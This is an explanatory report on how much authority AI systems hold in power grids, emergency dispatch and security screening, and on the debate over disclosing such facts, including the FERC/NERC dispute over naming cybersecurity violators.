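# Disclosing what AI may decide in critical infrastructure without helping attackers

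## Decision authority and the facts that could be disclosed about it

Critical infrastructure consists of the assets and systems that keep a society's basic functions going, such as electricity, water, transport, health care, communications and emergency response. The companies and public bodies that run these services increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI). Some AI systems only forecast demand or flag worn parts. Others recommend actions to the person on duty, and a few carry out actions themselves.

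People who depend on a service have an interest in knowing what an AI system may decide about them and who is responsible for the result. Operators have to protect the service from attack, and many fear that publishing details of the system would help an attacker. The main positions on disclosure are to withhold the details, to publish them, or to show them only to regulators and other vetted reviewers. Debates over these positions often group very different facts together as "information about the AI", such as the name of the manager responsible for a system and the exact reading at which the system acts.

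### What decision authority means

Decision authority covers what an AI system is permitted to decide or do, under what conditions, and which human can approve, stop or reverse its decisions and actions. It does not cover how the model works internally, how often it is right, or how much of the surrounding service is automated.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an organisation rate each AI agent (software that takes actions towards a goal) twice, once for what it is able to do and once for what it may do. The ability rating sets an upper limit on the permitted level, which the organisation chooses according to the possible harm, whether anyone can undo the action, and how much responsibility it is prepared to accept. The researchers, who all work for the oil company ExxonMobil, compare the agent to an employee who could do a job alone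 but still needs a signature. They applied the method to a data-engineering agent already in use at the company and set its permitted level below its ability.

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) draw a similar distinction between what an agent can do and how independently it works. With the same model and tools, a developer can still choose how often the agent must stop and consult its user. They also describe an agent that has only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised, so it works very independently even though it can do very little.

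A system's accuracy does not determine its decision authority. A forecasting model that is right 99 times in 100 may be authorized only to display a number on a screen, while a simple protective relay, which compares one reading with a fixed value, may cut off a town's power without human approval. The overall level of automation in a service does not show how much authority its AI has either, since a control room can run on hundreds of conventional automatic controllers and use its one AI system only for advice.

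Decision authority also varies in scale. In *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, a paper for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, Miller (2005) distinguishes how independently a machine acts from how broad a task it receives and how many resources it controls. An assistant who may commit $5,000 without asking has more autonomy than one who must ask about anything over $100. By the same reasoning, "may disconnect customers without approval" is an incomplete description unless it includes the number of customers.

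### The scale of authority levels

The usual starting point for grading authority is the ten-level scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which describes how a human and a computer can divide a decision. In the later wording of *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), the computer offers no help at level 1 and suggests a single course of action at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. At level 7 it acts and then informs the human. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human.

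Parasuraman and colleagues also applied the scale separately to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can rank high on the first two and low on the last, which is one reason why an outsider can learn little about a service's authority from a single figure for how automated it is.

A public description needs fewer than ten levels. Miller cut the range to seven categories, including "None" for a task that the human does not delegate. Four levels are enough to show the changes that matter most to someone affected by a decision.

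| Authority level | What the AI system may do | What the human does | Nearest level on the ten-point scale | Nearest category in Miller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advising | Offer information, criticism or a recommendation | Decides and sees to the action | 2 to 4 | Monitor, Recommend |
| Acting after approval | Carry out an action once a human agrees | Agrees or refuses beforehand | 5 | Approval |
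| Acting unless vetoed | Proceed if no human objects in time | Can intervene before the action takes effect | 6 | Override |
| Acting alone | Act without waiting for anyone | Learns of the action afterwards, if at all, and may be able to reverse it | 7 to 10 | Inform, Full |

An override is a human's power to stop or reverse the system's action, together with the time available to use it. A system at the last level, where it acts alone, can still have an override. For example, a system that cuts the power and lets an engineer restore it afterwards acts alone, because nobody had a chance to prevent the cut.

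Published scales divide the range at different places, so a level number can mislead if the scale isn't named. In the 2024 concept paper of EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, a Level 3 system has full authority to make and carry out decisions, with a human monitoring from a distance or not involved. In Zheng and colleagues' scheme, a Level 3 system is supervised, but the level still covers actions that a human has approved, actions that someone can reverse, and unapproved actions with some other safeguard. A reader who learned only that a water company's AI runs "at level 3" could not tell whether a person must approve closing a valve.

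One system can also have several levels of authority at once. In Miller's example of an unmanned aircraft on a photography mission, the automation needs approval to get a plane into the air, has full authority to fly it to the target, and may only make recommendations about the photograph. An accurate description of authority therefore has to specify at least the task and the conditions under which it applies.

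### An invented example: a regional grid operator

A hypothetical grid operator supplies two million customers and uses an AI system to decide whose power to cut when demand exceeds supply. Cutting off some customers protects the rest, because the whole grid can collapse if demand stays above supply.

In a sudden shortage, such as when a large power station fails, the system disconnects groups of customers within seconds, without human approval. It may disconnect at most a tenth of all customers in this way, and never a hospital. The duty engineer can halt further disconnections and order power restored, but cannot prevent the first disconnection. In a slow shortage, such as a cold evening when forecast demand exceeds supply, the system lists districts to disconnect about an hour ahead. It disconnects them only if the duty engineer approves the list.

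The operator also has a fallback, a way to run the service when the AI system is off or has failed. In a sudden shortage, conventional relays then disconnect preset groups, while in a slow one the engineers work through a rota.

How much an AI may decide alone depends on how fast the event unfolds. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) sort human oversight of AI in critical infrastructure into four modes. They allow full automation for balancing load within milliseconds and stopping electrical failures from spreading, because people are physically too slow for these tasks, but only if the design itself keeps the system safe. They require a human to approve high-consequence decisions, such as restoring service, before the system carries them out.

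### What "a human is in the loop" leaves open

Operators often describe oversight by saying that a human is "in the loop". Sharma and Pursiainen use that phrase only when the system cannot proceed without approval, and say a human is "on the loop" when a supervisor watches and can interrupt. Everyday use is looser, so the invented operator could say that both of its arrangements have a human "in the loop" because an engineer is on duty during each. In a sudden shortage, however, that engineer has no say in the first disconnection.

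The same strict approval rule can leave an engineer with more or less real power over the outcome. In the slow shortage, the engineer might have twenty minutes, see the demand forecast and the alternatives, and be free to refuse the list without asking anyone. Any one of these changes would reduce the engineer's power without changing the wording of the rule: allowing only thirty seconds, showing only the list and an "approve" button, or requiring anyone who refuses to wake a senior manager and justify the refusal.

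Engineers have discussed time longer than any other condition. Miller warned that an override may not come soon enough, and that a late intervention might itself make a system unstable. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian government cyber security agencies, worked with seven partner agencies to issue guidance on AI in operational technology, the equipment that controls physical processes. They advise caution wherever AI directly influences control, because a problem can grow before operators notice it.

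A supervisor also needs a source of information other than the AI system. An engineer who sees the grid only through the system's output can't detect an error unless that output looks absurd. The agencies therefore recommend training staff to check AI output against other sensors, and they warn that heavy reliance on AI erodes the manual skills people need when it fails. Zheng and colleagues note that even a system with authority only to advise can worsen human decisions.

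Standing means having the competence, rank and freedom to say no. The European Union's AI Act, as Sharma and Pursiainen summarise it, requires the overseers of high-risk systems to have the necessary competence, training and authority. EASA (2026) wrote in a paper for a conference of civil aviation directors that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It suggests that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations as well as normal ones.

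Approval does not make an action easier to undo. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action, determined by the tools and the practical difficulty of going back, regardless of who authorised it. The invented operator can restore power to a district in minutes, but it cannot undo any harm done in a home where medical equipment stopped, whether an engineer approved the cut or the AI system made it alone.

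### Public accountability

Public accountability means that a named body must explain and justify its conduct to outsiders who can question and judge it, and that the body may face consequences as a result. This definition follows Bovens (2007), *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, which calls the body the "actor" and the outsiders the "forum". The forum might be a parliament, a court, an auditor or a journalist. Consequences range from a fine to a ruined reputation, and they need not come from the forum. For example, an ombudsman who can punish nobody may still expose a failure on which parliament then acts. Bovens insists that some consequence be possible, since otherwise the actor is merely volunteering information.

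If the invented operator published a page about its AI system on its website, that would be transparency. The page would become part of an accountability relationship if the energy regulator could summon the operator after a disputed disconnection, question the account on the page and impose a penalty. Bovens calls openness a very important prerequisite for accountability because it may give a forum the facts it needs, but he says it is not enough on its own.

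Two later works adapt this model to algorithms. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) adds the public as a third party beside the developer or operator and the regulator, so that people harmed by a system can gain recognition and seek redress. According to *Accountability Capture* (2025), record-keeping supports accountability when the records help someone give an account to a forum. A log that no regulator, court or customer can demand would not do this.

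Accountability is also harder in large organisations because so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders cannot tell whom to question. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. AI adds more contributors, including the developer and the supplier. One remedy is to hold the whole organisation to account, and another is to start with the person at the top. In aviation, EASA considers the existing accountability arrangements unaffected while a human keeps full oversight, but expects to have to reconsider them once authority passes to the system.

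### Obscurity, uplift and mosaics

Security through obscurity means using attackers' ignorance of how a system works as a main defence. For example, a company might leave a remote maintenance connection without a password and rely only on outsiders not knowing it exists. A secret password is a different kind of protection because the owner can replace it within minutes of a leak, whereas an owner whose whole design has leaked may have to rebuild the system.

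Attacker uplift is the help that a disclosure gives an attacker beyond what that attacker could already learn. The address of a large substation that anyone can see from the road gives almost none. An internal network diagram can give much more. CISA and ASD's ACSC list such diagrams, along with asset inventories and schematics, among the engineering data that adversaries value highly and that stay valuable for years. Uplift depends as much on what attackers could already learn as on the content disclosed, so the same document can help them a lot in one country and not at all in another where a regulator published it long ago.

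The mosaic effect occurs when facts that are harmless on their own become useful to an attacker when combined. A procurement notice may name a supplier, a trade article may name the product, and a job advertisement may mention how few people staff the control room at night. An outsider who combines them learns which product the site runs and when the fewest people are watching it. The agencies describe a related danger inside organisations, where an operator that gathers its operational data in one place to train an AI model also creates a more valuable target.

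### The facts an operator could disclose

The invented operator could disclose at least fourteen separate facts about its system. The table does not rank them, and its figures are also invented.

| Fact | Its content in the invented case |
|---|---|
| Existence and purpose | An AI system chooses which customers lose power in a shortage |
| Authority level | It acts alone in a sudden shortage, on at most a tenth of customers, and after approval in a slow one |
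| Accountable person | The director of system operations answers for every disconnection, including those the AI system makes alone |
| Override | The duty engineer can halt further cuts and restore power, but cannot prevent the first cut in a sudden shortage |
| Fallback | Conventional relays and a rota take over when the AI system is off |
| Changes of authority | The system only advised in its first year; the operator then widened its authority on a stated date, for stated reasons |
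| Counts of autonomous actions and overrides | Last year it acted alone 6 times and engineers cut 2 of those actions short; they refused 3 of its 11 proposals |
| Audit results | An outside auditor's findings on whether the system stayed within its authority, and the faults still open |
| Incidents | Each occasion on which the system caused or nearly caused harm, with the cause and the remedy |
| Error rates | How often it cuts supply with no real shortage, and how often it fails to act in a real one |
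| Supplier | The company that built the system and the company that maintains it |
| Thresholds | The exact readings and delays that trigger a disconnection |
| Inputs and sensor sites | The measurements the system uses and the places where the instruments stand |
| Code and model | The software and the trained model itself |

A careful operator would already have much of this information. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to keep an inventory of AI components, log their inputs and outputs, set the conditions for returning to non-AI control, and require suppliers to explain how AI is built into their products. They also recommend logging the AI system under an identity distinct from any human user's, without which nobody could count how often the system acted alone.

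The operator could disclose several of these facts in general terms and withhold the details. It could state that the AI "acts alone in a sudden shortage", which is a condition and so belongs to the authority level, without disclosing the exact reading that counts as sudden, which is a threshold. It could also publish the annual total of autonomous disconnections without the log giving the minute and place of each one, and an auditor's overall verdict without the list of weaknesses behind it.

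## What AI decides in power grids, emergency services and security systems

Operators of real systems publish far less than the fourteen facts listed for the invented grid operator. Outsiders can usually learn what a system is for, and descriptions of how staff use it often reveal its authority level. Information about the override and the fallback is harder to find. The table covers systems that were in use or on trial at some point between 2018 and 2025.

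| System | Authority level | Who can override | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer Autopilot, Swiss grid | Acts alone | Not stated; staff check the results | Operator's website and a job advertisement |
| GridOptions, Dutch grid | Advises | Control-room staff choose and carry out every action | Research papers |
| Genie, California grid (pilot) | Advises | Staff who review outage requests | Supplier's announcement and trade press |
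| Aurelian's phone agent, US call centres | Acts alone on routine calls | Unclear; it transfers calls it judges urgent | Press report |
| Cardiac arrest alerts, Copenhagen | Advises | The dispatcher | Published trial |
| ALERTCalifornia smoke detection | Advises | Fire agency staff | University and fire agency announcements |
| ShotSpotter gunshot detection | Advises, after discarding some sounds alone | Company reviewers, then police | City audits, among other sources |
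| Evolv weapons scanners, New York subway (pilot) | Advises | Police officers at the scanner | City and police announcements |
| Omnilert gun detection, Baltimore County schools | Advises | School safety staff | A mistaken police response |
| Live face recognition, New Orleans | Sends alerts alone; officers decide on a stop | The officer who receives the alert | Newspaper investigation |
| Live face recognition, London | Advises | Police officers on the street | Police reports |

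### Power grids

The Swiss system has the most authority of the three grid systems in the table. A grid stays at its normal frequency, 50 hertz in Europe, only while generation and consumption match. When they depart from the schedule, the national transmission operator, Swissgrid, pays for "control energy" to correct the imbalance. Steiner explains in *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, a post on Swissgrid's website, that the Optimizer Autopilot decides which control energy the grid needs, picks the cheapest offers and activates them fully automatically.

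At first the system only gave advice to control-room staff. They hardly used it, partly because it took too much of their time, and the company brought in interns to raise the usage rate. Between January and May 2025 the project team put a fully automatic version into operation. Swissgrid's job advertisement *ML & Optimization Engineer* describes the company as the first European transmission operator to run such a system.

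Steiner is unusually open about the change in authority, giving its date and the reasons for it, but he is vague about the human role. He says operators "maintain an overview" and regularly check the results, which could mean watching each purchase as it happens or reading a report the next morning. He does not explain whether an operator can stop a purchase before it takes effect, or how Swissgrid balances the grid when the autopilot is off. He also gives no test results from before the change. The system's task is narrow, and nothing in the post suggests that it can disconnect customers.

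TenneT, which runs the Dutch transmission grid, has given its system much less authority. Its GridOptions tool suggests ways to relieve overloaded lines by changing how they connect at substations, and a human carries out every action. The tool shows several plans with the advantages and disadvantages of each, so the operator can choose among them instead of just accepting or rejecting one recommendation. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), whose research consortium includes TenneT, call it one of the first AI decision-support tools in a transmission operator's control room in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*.

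GridOptions has little authority even though its advice is good. TenneT's own paper, *GridOptions Tool*, reports that the tool's plans improved significantly on the strategies operators already knew. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) estimates that even simple plans could reduce line congestion by 10 to 20%, but notes that the tool covered only eight substations and was too slow for anything but day-ahead planning. Leyli-abadi and colleagues want it shown to be reliable, robust and explainable before anyone considers letting it operate more independently. They add that it still needed a way to measure its uncertainty and that a full risk assessment had not yet been done.

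California's grid operator, CAISO, has tested AI to help staff review requests to take lines, transformers or power stations out of service. It receives hundreds of these requests every day, and staff must check how each outage would affect the rest of the system. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* describes Genie, a set of AI agents that search the requests for important terms, compare them with past outages and point staff to the relevant operating procedures. All the tasks described in the article are advisory, although an executive at the supplier, OATI, said that California would become the first state to "actively manage power outages with AI". In July 2025, staff were still testing four agents one at a time, and OATI hoped to add Genie to the main outage software that December. Public sources do not make clear whether it did or whether the agents'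 authority has changed since.

Forecasting is the most common use of AI in power grids. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), by ERCOT, the grid operator that manages about 90% of Texas's electricity demand, lists tools that predict how much energy the grid's batteries will hold and how much power large flexible customers will use, from two hours to a week ahead. People and conventional software make the decisions that follow. ERCOT was also developing a tool to find faulty data behind odd market prices, because its existing rules could leave some errors undetected for more than six months.

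ERCOT's paper also suggests that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, could recommend actions to operators in an emergency, including cutting off customers to protect the grid. In August 2025 this was only a possible use, and the operator would still decide. Research has since continued in that direction. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reports that the US Department of Energy is funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. Walton (2026), in *Machine Learning Curves*, covers ERCOT's more recent work with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on planning new connections to the grid.

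It can also be hard to tell whether an automatic system counts as AI. At the Swiss company BKW Power Grid, a mathematical model calculates the best settings for the network every minute. A script selects the useful results and sends them automatically to transformers and generators, since applying every result would wear out the switches (Rothermann, 2025, *Den Netzbetrieb mit Modellen optimieren*). This may be conventional optimisation with no machine learning, but it changes physical equipment without waiting for a person, which GridOptions cannot do. A disclosure rule that covered only "AI" could therefore miss the system with more authority.

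Regulators have had to ask utilities how they use AI, too. On 17 September 2026 the New York Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations, and their policies for it, within 60 days. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that the commission was worried about errors, cyberattacks and a lack of transparency. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, told Utility Dive about general categories of use, such as customer service, inspections and early detection of equipment problems. Utilities will also have to report on their AI twice a year, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026).

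The commission's definition of an AI system covers software that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions". A utility could therefore produce a complete inventory in which a demand forecast and an automatic switch look much the same. The commission would need to ask separately how much authority each system has.

### The guidance on AI in operational technology

The December 2025 joint guidance from CISA, ASD's ACSC and partner agencies is the most direct official advice on how far AI should control physical equipment. It advises owners to limit AI's active control of that equipment unless a human is in the loop, because of safety risks and because AI may respond too slowly for some processes.

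The agencies recommend different safeguards for AI that gives advice and AI that controls equipment. If the AI only makes recommendations, owners can put them through their existing procedure for approving changes. If it rewrites the instructions that run the equipment, owners should build in points where a human must step in. A safety limit, a separate sensor's reading or a change in the equipment's state could trigger this intervention.

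The agencies are strictest about large language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. Genie, which contains such models, seems to fit this advice as long as it only helps staff review requests. ERCOT's idea of a model that recommends emergency disconnections is harder to judge, because the operator would make the decision but might have very little time to question the recommendation.

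Owners need a way to return to non-AI control, and emergency plans that explain how to bypass or replace the AI system. The agencies want suppliers to warn owners if the suppliers find signs that an AI product can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. They also want owners to be able to switch AI features off.

All of this is voluntary, and "limit" does not mean "ban". The guidance gives no number of seconds or customers beyond which a human must approve an action. The Swiss autopilot would be hard to reconcile with a strict reading of the human-in-the-loop advice, but an owner could argue that a narrow task with good safeguards is within the limit. European Union law is similarly flexible. Sharma and Pursiainen point out that the AI Act does not prohibit fully automated operation, even for high-risk systems such as the safety components of electricity, gas and water networks.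 The Act requires designers of high-risk systems to make human oversight possible.

### Emergency calls and wildfire detection

In the United States, the staff who answer 911 calls often answer a non-emergency line as well. Temkin (2025) reported in the TechCrunch article *911 centers are so understaffed, they're turning to AI to answer calls* that more than a dozen dispatch centres were using a voice agent from the start-up Aurelian on non-emergency calls. They included centres in Chattanooga, Tennessee, and Snohomish County, Washington. The agent takes complaints about noise and parking and reports of stolen wallets. It transfers the caller to a human dispatcher if it recognises an emergency, and otherwise writes a report or passes the details to the police.

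The phrase "AI answers non-emergency calls" understates the agent's authority. Callers do not always know how serious their situation is, and a complaint about shouting next door may turn out to concern an assault. The agent has to decide whether the call is routine, with no person listening. A public description should therefore include that decision. The most useful figure to publish with it would be the number of emergencies the agent failed to transfer.

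Wildfire detection leaves more of the decision to people. The University of California San Diego runs ALERTCalifornia, a network of more than 1,000 cameras. In 2023 the state fire agency, Cal Fire, began using AI to search the images for smoke. Staff look at each possible fire and decide whether to send crews. In the first two months, according to the project, the software found 77 fires before anyone called 911.

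Staff can reject a false alarm from an AI fire-detection system, but they can't overrule it when it misses a fire, because they receive no alert. For those fires, they still rely on the older network of lookouts, aircraft and people who phone when they see smoke. The same limit applies to every advisory system that decides what to bring to a person's attention, including those that screen for weapons and gunshots.

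### A trial of AI alerts to emergency dispatchers

In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest During Calls to Emergency Medical Services*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) measured how much AI advice changed the decisions of Copenhagen dispatchers who were free to ignore it. From September 2018 to the end of 2019, software analyzed live emergency calls and estimated whether the patient's heart had stopped. Recognizing this quickly lets the dispatcher tell the caller sooner how to begin chest compressions.

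The software examined 169,049 calls and flagged 5,242 of them. The researchers split the flagged calls at random. Dispatchers saw an alert in 2,581 calls and worked without one in the other 2,661. Medical records later confirmed a cardiac arrest in 318 of the calls with an alert and 336 of those without.

| | Alert shown | No alert shown |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Arrests the dispatcher recognised | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |

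The difference of 2.6 percentage points could have been due to chance (p = 0.15). Yet the software alone identified 85.0% of cardiac arrests, while dispatchers without alerts identified 77.5%. That advantage largely disappeared when the software could only alert dispatchers.

That result does not show that the software should have had more authority, because only 17.8% of its alerts concerned a real cardiac arrest, compared with 55.8% of the cases in which dispatchers suspected one. If the software had sent ambulances on its own, between four and five would have gone to false alarms for every one that went to a real arrest. Frequent false alarms may have led dispatchers to discount the alerts, although the trial was not designed to test this.

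Later work from Copenhagen found a similar gap in accuracy for strokes. Wenstrup, Havtorn and colleagues (2023), in *A retrospective study on machine learning-assisted stroke recognition for medical helpline calls*, ran software on recordings of calls from 2021. The software recognised 63.0% of strokes, compared with 52.7% for the call-takers, and a larger share of its warnings were correct. Because the software was run on recordings, the study could not measure whether call-takers would have acted on the warnings.

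Speech recognition has improved a great deal since 2018, so the trial's accuracy figures are out of date, but the trial's lesson about advice still applies. Swissgrid had the same problem when its control-room staff did not use a useful tool, and it responded by removing the human decision from the process. That is easier to justify for buying balancing energy than for deciding which caller gets an ambulance.

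### Gunshots, weapons and faces

ShotSpotter, a product of the US company SoundThinking, uses microphones across a city to detect gunfire. Software discards sounds that it does not classify as possible shots. Company employees listen to the rest, usually within a minute, and either dismiss them or send an alert to the police. The police decide how to respond. There are two human checks, but a private supplier carries out the first and the public can see little of it.

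City auditors have supplied much of the evidence on what police find when they respond to gunshot alerts. Chicago's Office of Inspector General (2021), in *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology*, examined 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. Police recorded evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 cases, or about 9%. The New York City Comptroller's 2024 audit found a similar rate. Of 940 alerts that police answered in June 2023, officers confirmed 122 as shootings (13%), judged 47 to be unfounded and could not confirm or rule out the other 771.

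An unconfirmed alert can still be a real shot, because a gunman may leave before the police arrive and officers may overlook the spent cartridges, so these figures are not error rates. They show how often the system sends officers into a neighbourhood expecting gunfire and how seldom they find proof of it. The Chicago inspectors also found that some officers treated a history of frequent alerts in an area as part of their reason for stopping or searching people there. The system's formal role was to report sounds, but its alerts had begun to influence decisions about people with no connection to any particular shot. Chicago switched ShotSpotter off in September 2024.

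Weapons scanners flag people for a guard or police officer to search. In the summer of 2024, New York police tried scanners made by Evolv at 20 subway stations for about a month. In 2,749 scans they found 12 knives and no guns, and 118 passengers set off false alarms. That November the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, accused Evolv of misleading customers about how well its scanners could detect weapons and ignore harmless objects. Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing, and some schools gained the right to cancel their contracts. The case was about the scanners' accuracy. There was less to discover about what they decide, since a person standing at the scanner decides whether to search.

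Overriding an AI alert does not always prevent harm, as an incident near Baltimore showed in October 2025. Omnilert software analysing camera images at Kenwood High School misidentified a student's bag of crisps as a gun. According to the principal's letter to families, the district's safety staff reviewed the alert and cancelled it. The principal did not realise this and reported the matter to the school's police officer, who called for support. Armed police then handcuffed the 16-year-old student.

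This system is only advisory on the authority scale, and a human did overrule it, but the cancellation did not reach everyone who had received the alert. A published statement that "trained staff verify every alert" would have been accurate, but it would not have warned parents of this weakness. Parents would also have needed to know whether anyone could act on an alert before staff finished verifying it.

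The public learned from *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (MacMillan and Schaffer, 2025), published in The Washington Post, that a private network of more than 200 cameras had been scanning the city's streets for wanted people. When the software found a likely match, it sent an alert straight to officers' phones. A 2022 city ordinance allowed police to use face recognition only to look for particular suspects in violent crimes. Trained examiners were supposed to check the matches, but the live alerts skipped that step. The police chief paused the alerts in April 2025, shortly before the article appeared.

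London's Metropolitan Police announces its deployments of similar technology and publishes the results, including 962 arrests and 10 false alerts from more than 3 million faces in the year to September 2025. After an alert, officers decide whether to stop the person. In New Orleans, too, the software picks out a face and an officer makes the stop, so the AI has almost the same authority in both cities. New Orleans residents learned about their city's system from reporters, about two years after the alerts began.

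## The case for withholding: small details can help an attacker

For years, American regulators and campaigners have argued about whether the public may know which power companies broke the grid's cybersecurity rules, or whether disclosure would help attackers. The dispute is unrelated to AI. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the rules and fines companies that break them. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), a government regulator, approves the rules and can review each fine.

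NERC sends FERC a notice of penalty for each fine. For ten years, the public version described the violation but left out the company's name. In 2019, FERC and NERC staff proposed publishing the names, but a year later they made the notices entirely secret instead. By then Michael Mabee, a grid security campaigner, had sued for the names in the older notices, and the case was still running in 2025.

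### Why a small detail could matter

Someone who wants to cause a blackout may not care which company suffers it, and will do best to attack the one with the weakest defences. FERC warned in a 2006 rule, quoted in FERC and NERC's *Joint Staff White Paper on Notices of Penalty* (2019), that merely identifying a company with a vulnerable system could let attackers "focus on a particular entity".

Infrastructure is also slow to repair. A company can update its office software in a day, but substation equipment may stay in service for decades, and some of it cannot meet modern security standards. FERC's *Defendant's Corrected Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), filed in Mabee's lawsuit, gives the example of old devices that accept only very short passwords. Companies can apply for formal exceptions for such devices, and some public notices mention these exceptions. A company could therefore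 correct every violation in a notice and still own the weak device that the notice revealed. FERC adds that even a completed repair may not work, and that finding out takes time.

An attack on the grid can hurt people who had no say in the disclosure, including hospital patients and anyone waiting for an ambulance. Barry Kuehnle, a cybersecurity adviser at FERC, argued in a sworn statement filed with the motion that a cyberattack can hit many regions at once and, unlike a storm, may last for months. He compared an attack on the grid with the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, a fuel pipeline whose control equipment resembles the grid's. He thought similar attacks on dozens of utilities could affect the safety of millions of Americans.

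A regulator that withholds a fact can also release it later if withholding it turns out to be unnecessary, but nobody can recall a fact once it is on the internet. Releasing a record to one person under freedom-of-information law is just as hard to undo because, as FERC argued, whatever one requester receives is available to everyone. Mabee, for example, posts the records he obtains on his blog.

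FERC's case in the lawsuit relies most heavily on the mosaic effect, in which pieces of information reveal more together than they do separately. A company's name is not secret, but combining it with an anonymous public notice shows which company had which weakness. FERC therefore judged each name alongside what the notice already revealed. Courts have accepted this kind of reasoning in other cases.

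These points support secrecy even if any one release is very unlikely to lead to an attack. Suppose that publishing a company's name raised the chance of a $10 billion blackout by one in 100,000. The expected cost would be $100,000, which is a lot for publishing one name. If the added chance were one in a billion, the expected cost would be $10. The case for secrecy therefore depends on how much a disclosure adds to the risk, which has to be estimated separately from the size of the possible disaster.

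### How CEII works

When FERC withholds a name, it relies mainly on a legal category called Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII). The double name reflects two overlapping definitions. Congress wrote the "electric" definition into the FAST Act of 2015. It covers information about critical parts of the high-voltage grid, if FERC or the Secretary of Energy designates that information for protection. A part is critical if its loss would harm national security, the economy, or public health or safety.

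The "energy" definition is FERC's own and is older. It covers specific engineering, vulnerability or detailed design information that meets four conditions:

- it gives details about producing, moving or distributing energy
- it could be useful to a person planning an attack
- it is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the law that lets anyone request federal records
- it does more than give the general location of the infrastructure.

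The FAST Act exempts both kinds of information from FOIA. The federal appeals court in Washington noted the exemption in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. Department of Energy* (2021), and FERC cites the case for that general point. Mabee's lawsuit is about whether a violator's name is CEII in the first place.

To request protection, NERC or a company marks the information as CEII, explains why it qualifies and proposes how long the protection should last. FERC then keeps it from the public before anyone decides whether the request is justified. An official called the CEII Coordinator decides that after consulting technical staff, but might not do so until somebody asks to see the information. NERC requested protection for the violator's name in all but one of the cybersecurity notices it filed from July 2010. According to FERC and NERC, FERC staff assessed none of these requests until 2018,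 when someone first asked for a name under FOIA.

Mabee (2025), in *Fifth Declaration of Michael Mabee*, quotes the rule on how long a designation lasts. It can last up to five years, and FERC can renew it. FERC can also remove it early if disclosure could no longer help someone impair the energy system. Even after the five years run out, FERC continues to treat the information as non-public until the Coordinator removes the designation, and the Coordinator must first give the sender at least five business days to object.

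FERC's regulations let outsiders apply for CEII by explaining why they need it and signing a non-disclosure agreement, and FERC can also share it with other authorities. A researcher who obtained a notice this way could study it but could not tell the company's customers what it contained. The FAST Act also required FERC to set penalties for its own staff and Energy Department staff who knowingly disclose CEII without permission.

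### The 2019 proposal and the 2020 reversal

By 2019 FERC was receiving more requests for the names than ever before, by a wide margin, and it had released a few. Staff at FERC and NERC concluded that the existing notices withheld the wrong information. The public version gave details of the violation but not the name, so anyone who learned the name would have both. An employee might leak it, or a reader might work it out from minor details in the notice.

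In August 2019 FERC and NERC staff proposed to reverse the arrangement. A public cover letter would give the company's name, the standard it had broken and the penalty. A confidential attachment would describe the violation, the repair and any weaknesses in the company's systems, and identify the exact requirement broken within the standard. One standard can cover everything from staff training to background checks, so a reader who knows only the standard cannot tell what went wrong.

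As further safeguards, NERC would file a notice only after the company had fixed the violation, and it could still ask FERC to protect a name in exceptional cases. Staff accepted that hackers might probe a named company's systems more often or send its employees more fraudulent emails. But they thought that the three published facts would not help anyone mount an "informed, focused attack", and that hiding the details would make the grid safer than it was under the existing format.

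| Arrangement | Company's name | Standard and penalty | Details of the violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from July 2010 | Secret | Public | Partly public |
| Proposal of August 2019 | Public | Public | Secret |
| Practice from September 2020 | Secret | Secret | Secret |

FERC received 77 sets of comments, from utilities, trade groups, private citizens and government bodies. The Department of Energy (2019), whose head has the power to designate CEII, wrote that it "generally supports" the new format. The utilities and their trade groups opposed it. Utility Dive reported their warning that publishing the information could make cyberattacks more focused and more likely to succeed. Five trade groups wrote jointly that transparency "also can benefit malicious actors". In January 2019, before the proposal existed, NRECA (2019), the association of rural electricity cooperatives, had joined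 other trade groups in objecting to Mabee's requests on national security grounds.

In September 2020 staff issued a second white paper that reversed their recommendation. According to Utility Dive, the comments had convinced them that publishing information about violations endangered the grid. The debate had begun with requests for more information, but after the reversal all the filings became non-public and NERC stopped posting even the redacted versions.

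Staff also argued that making companies obey did not require naming them publicly. FERC's spokesperson told Utility Dive that the law relies mainly on "the prospect of substantial penalties – not public scrutiny". This describes how Congress designed the system, and a fine can deter a company without publicity. But it does not show that the fines are large enough, and outsiders could no longer check once the amounts were secret.

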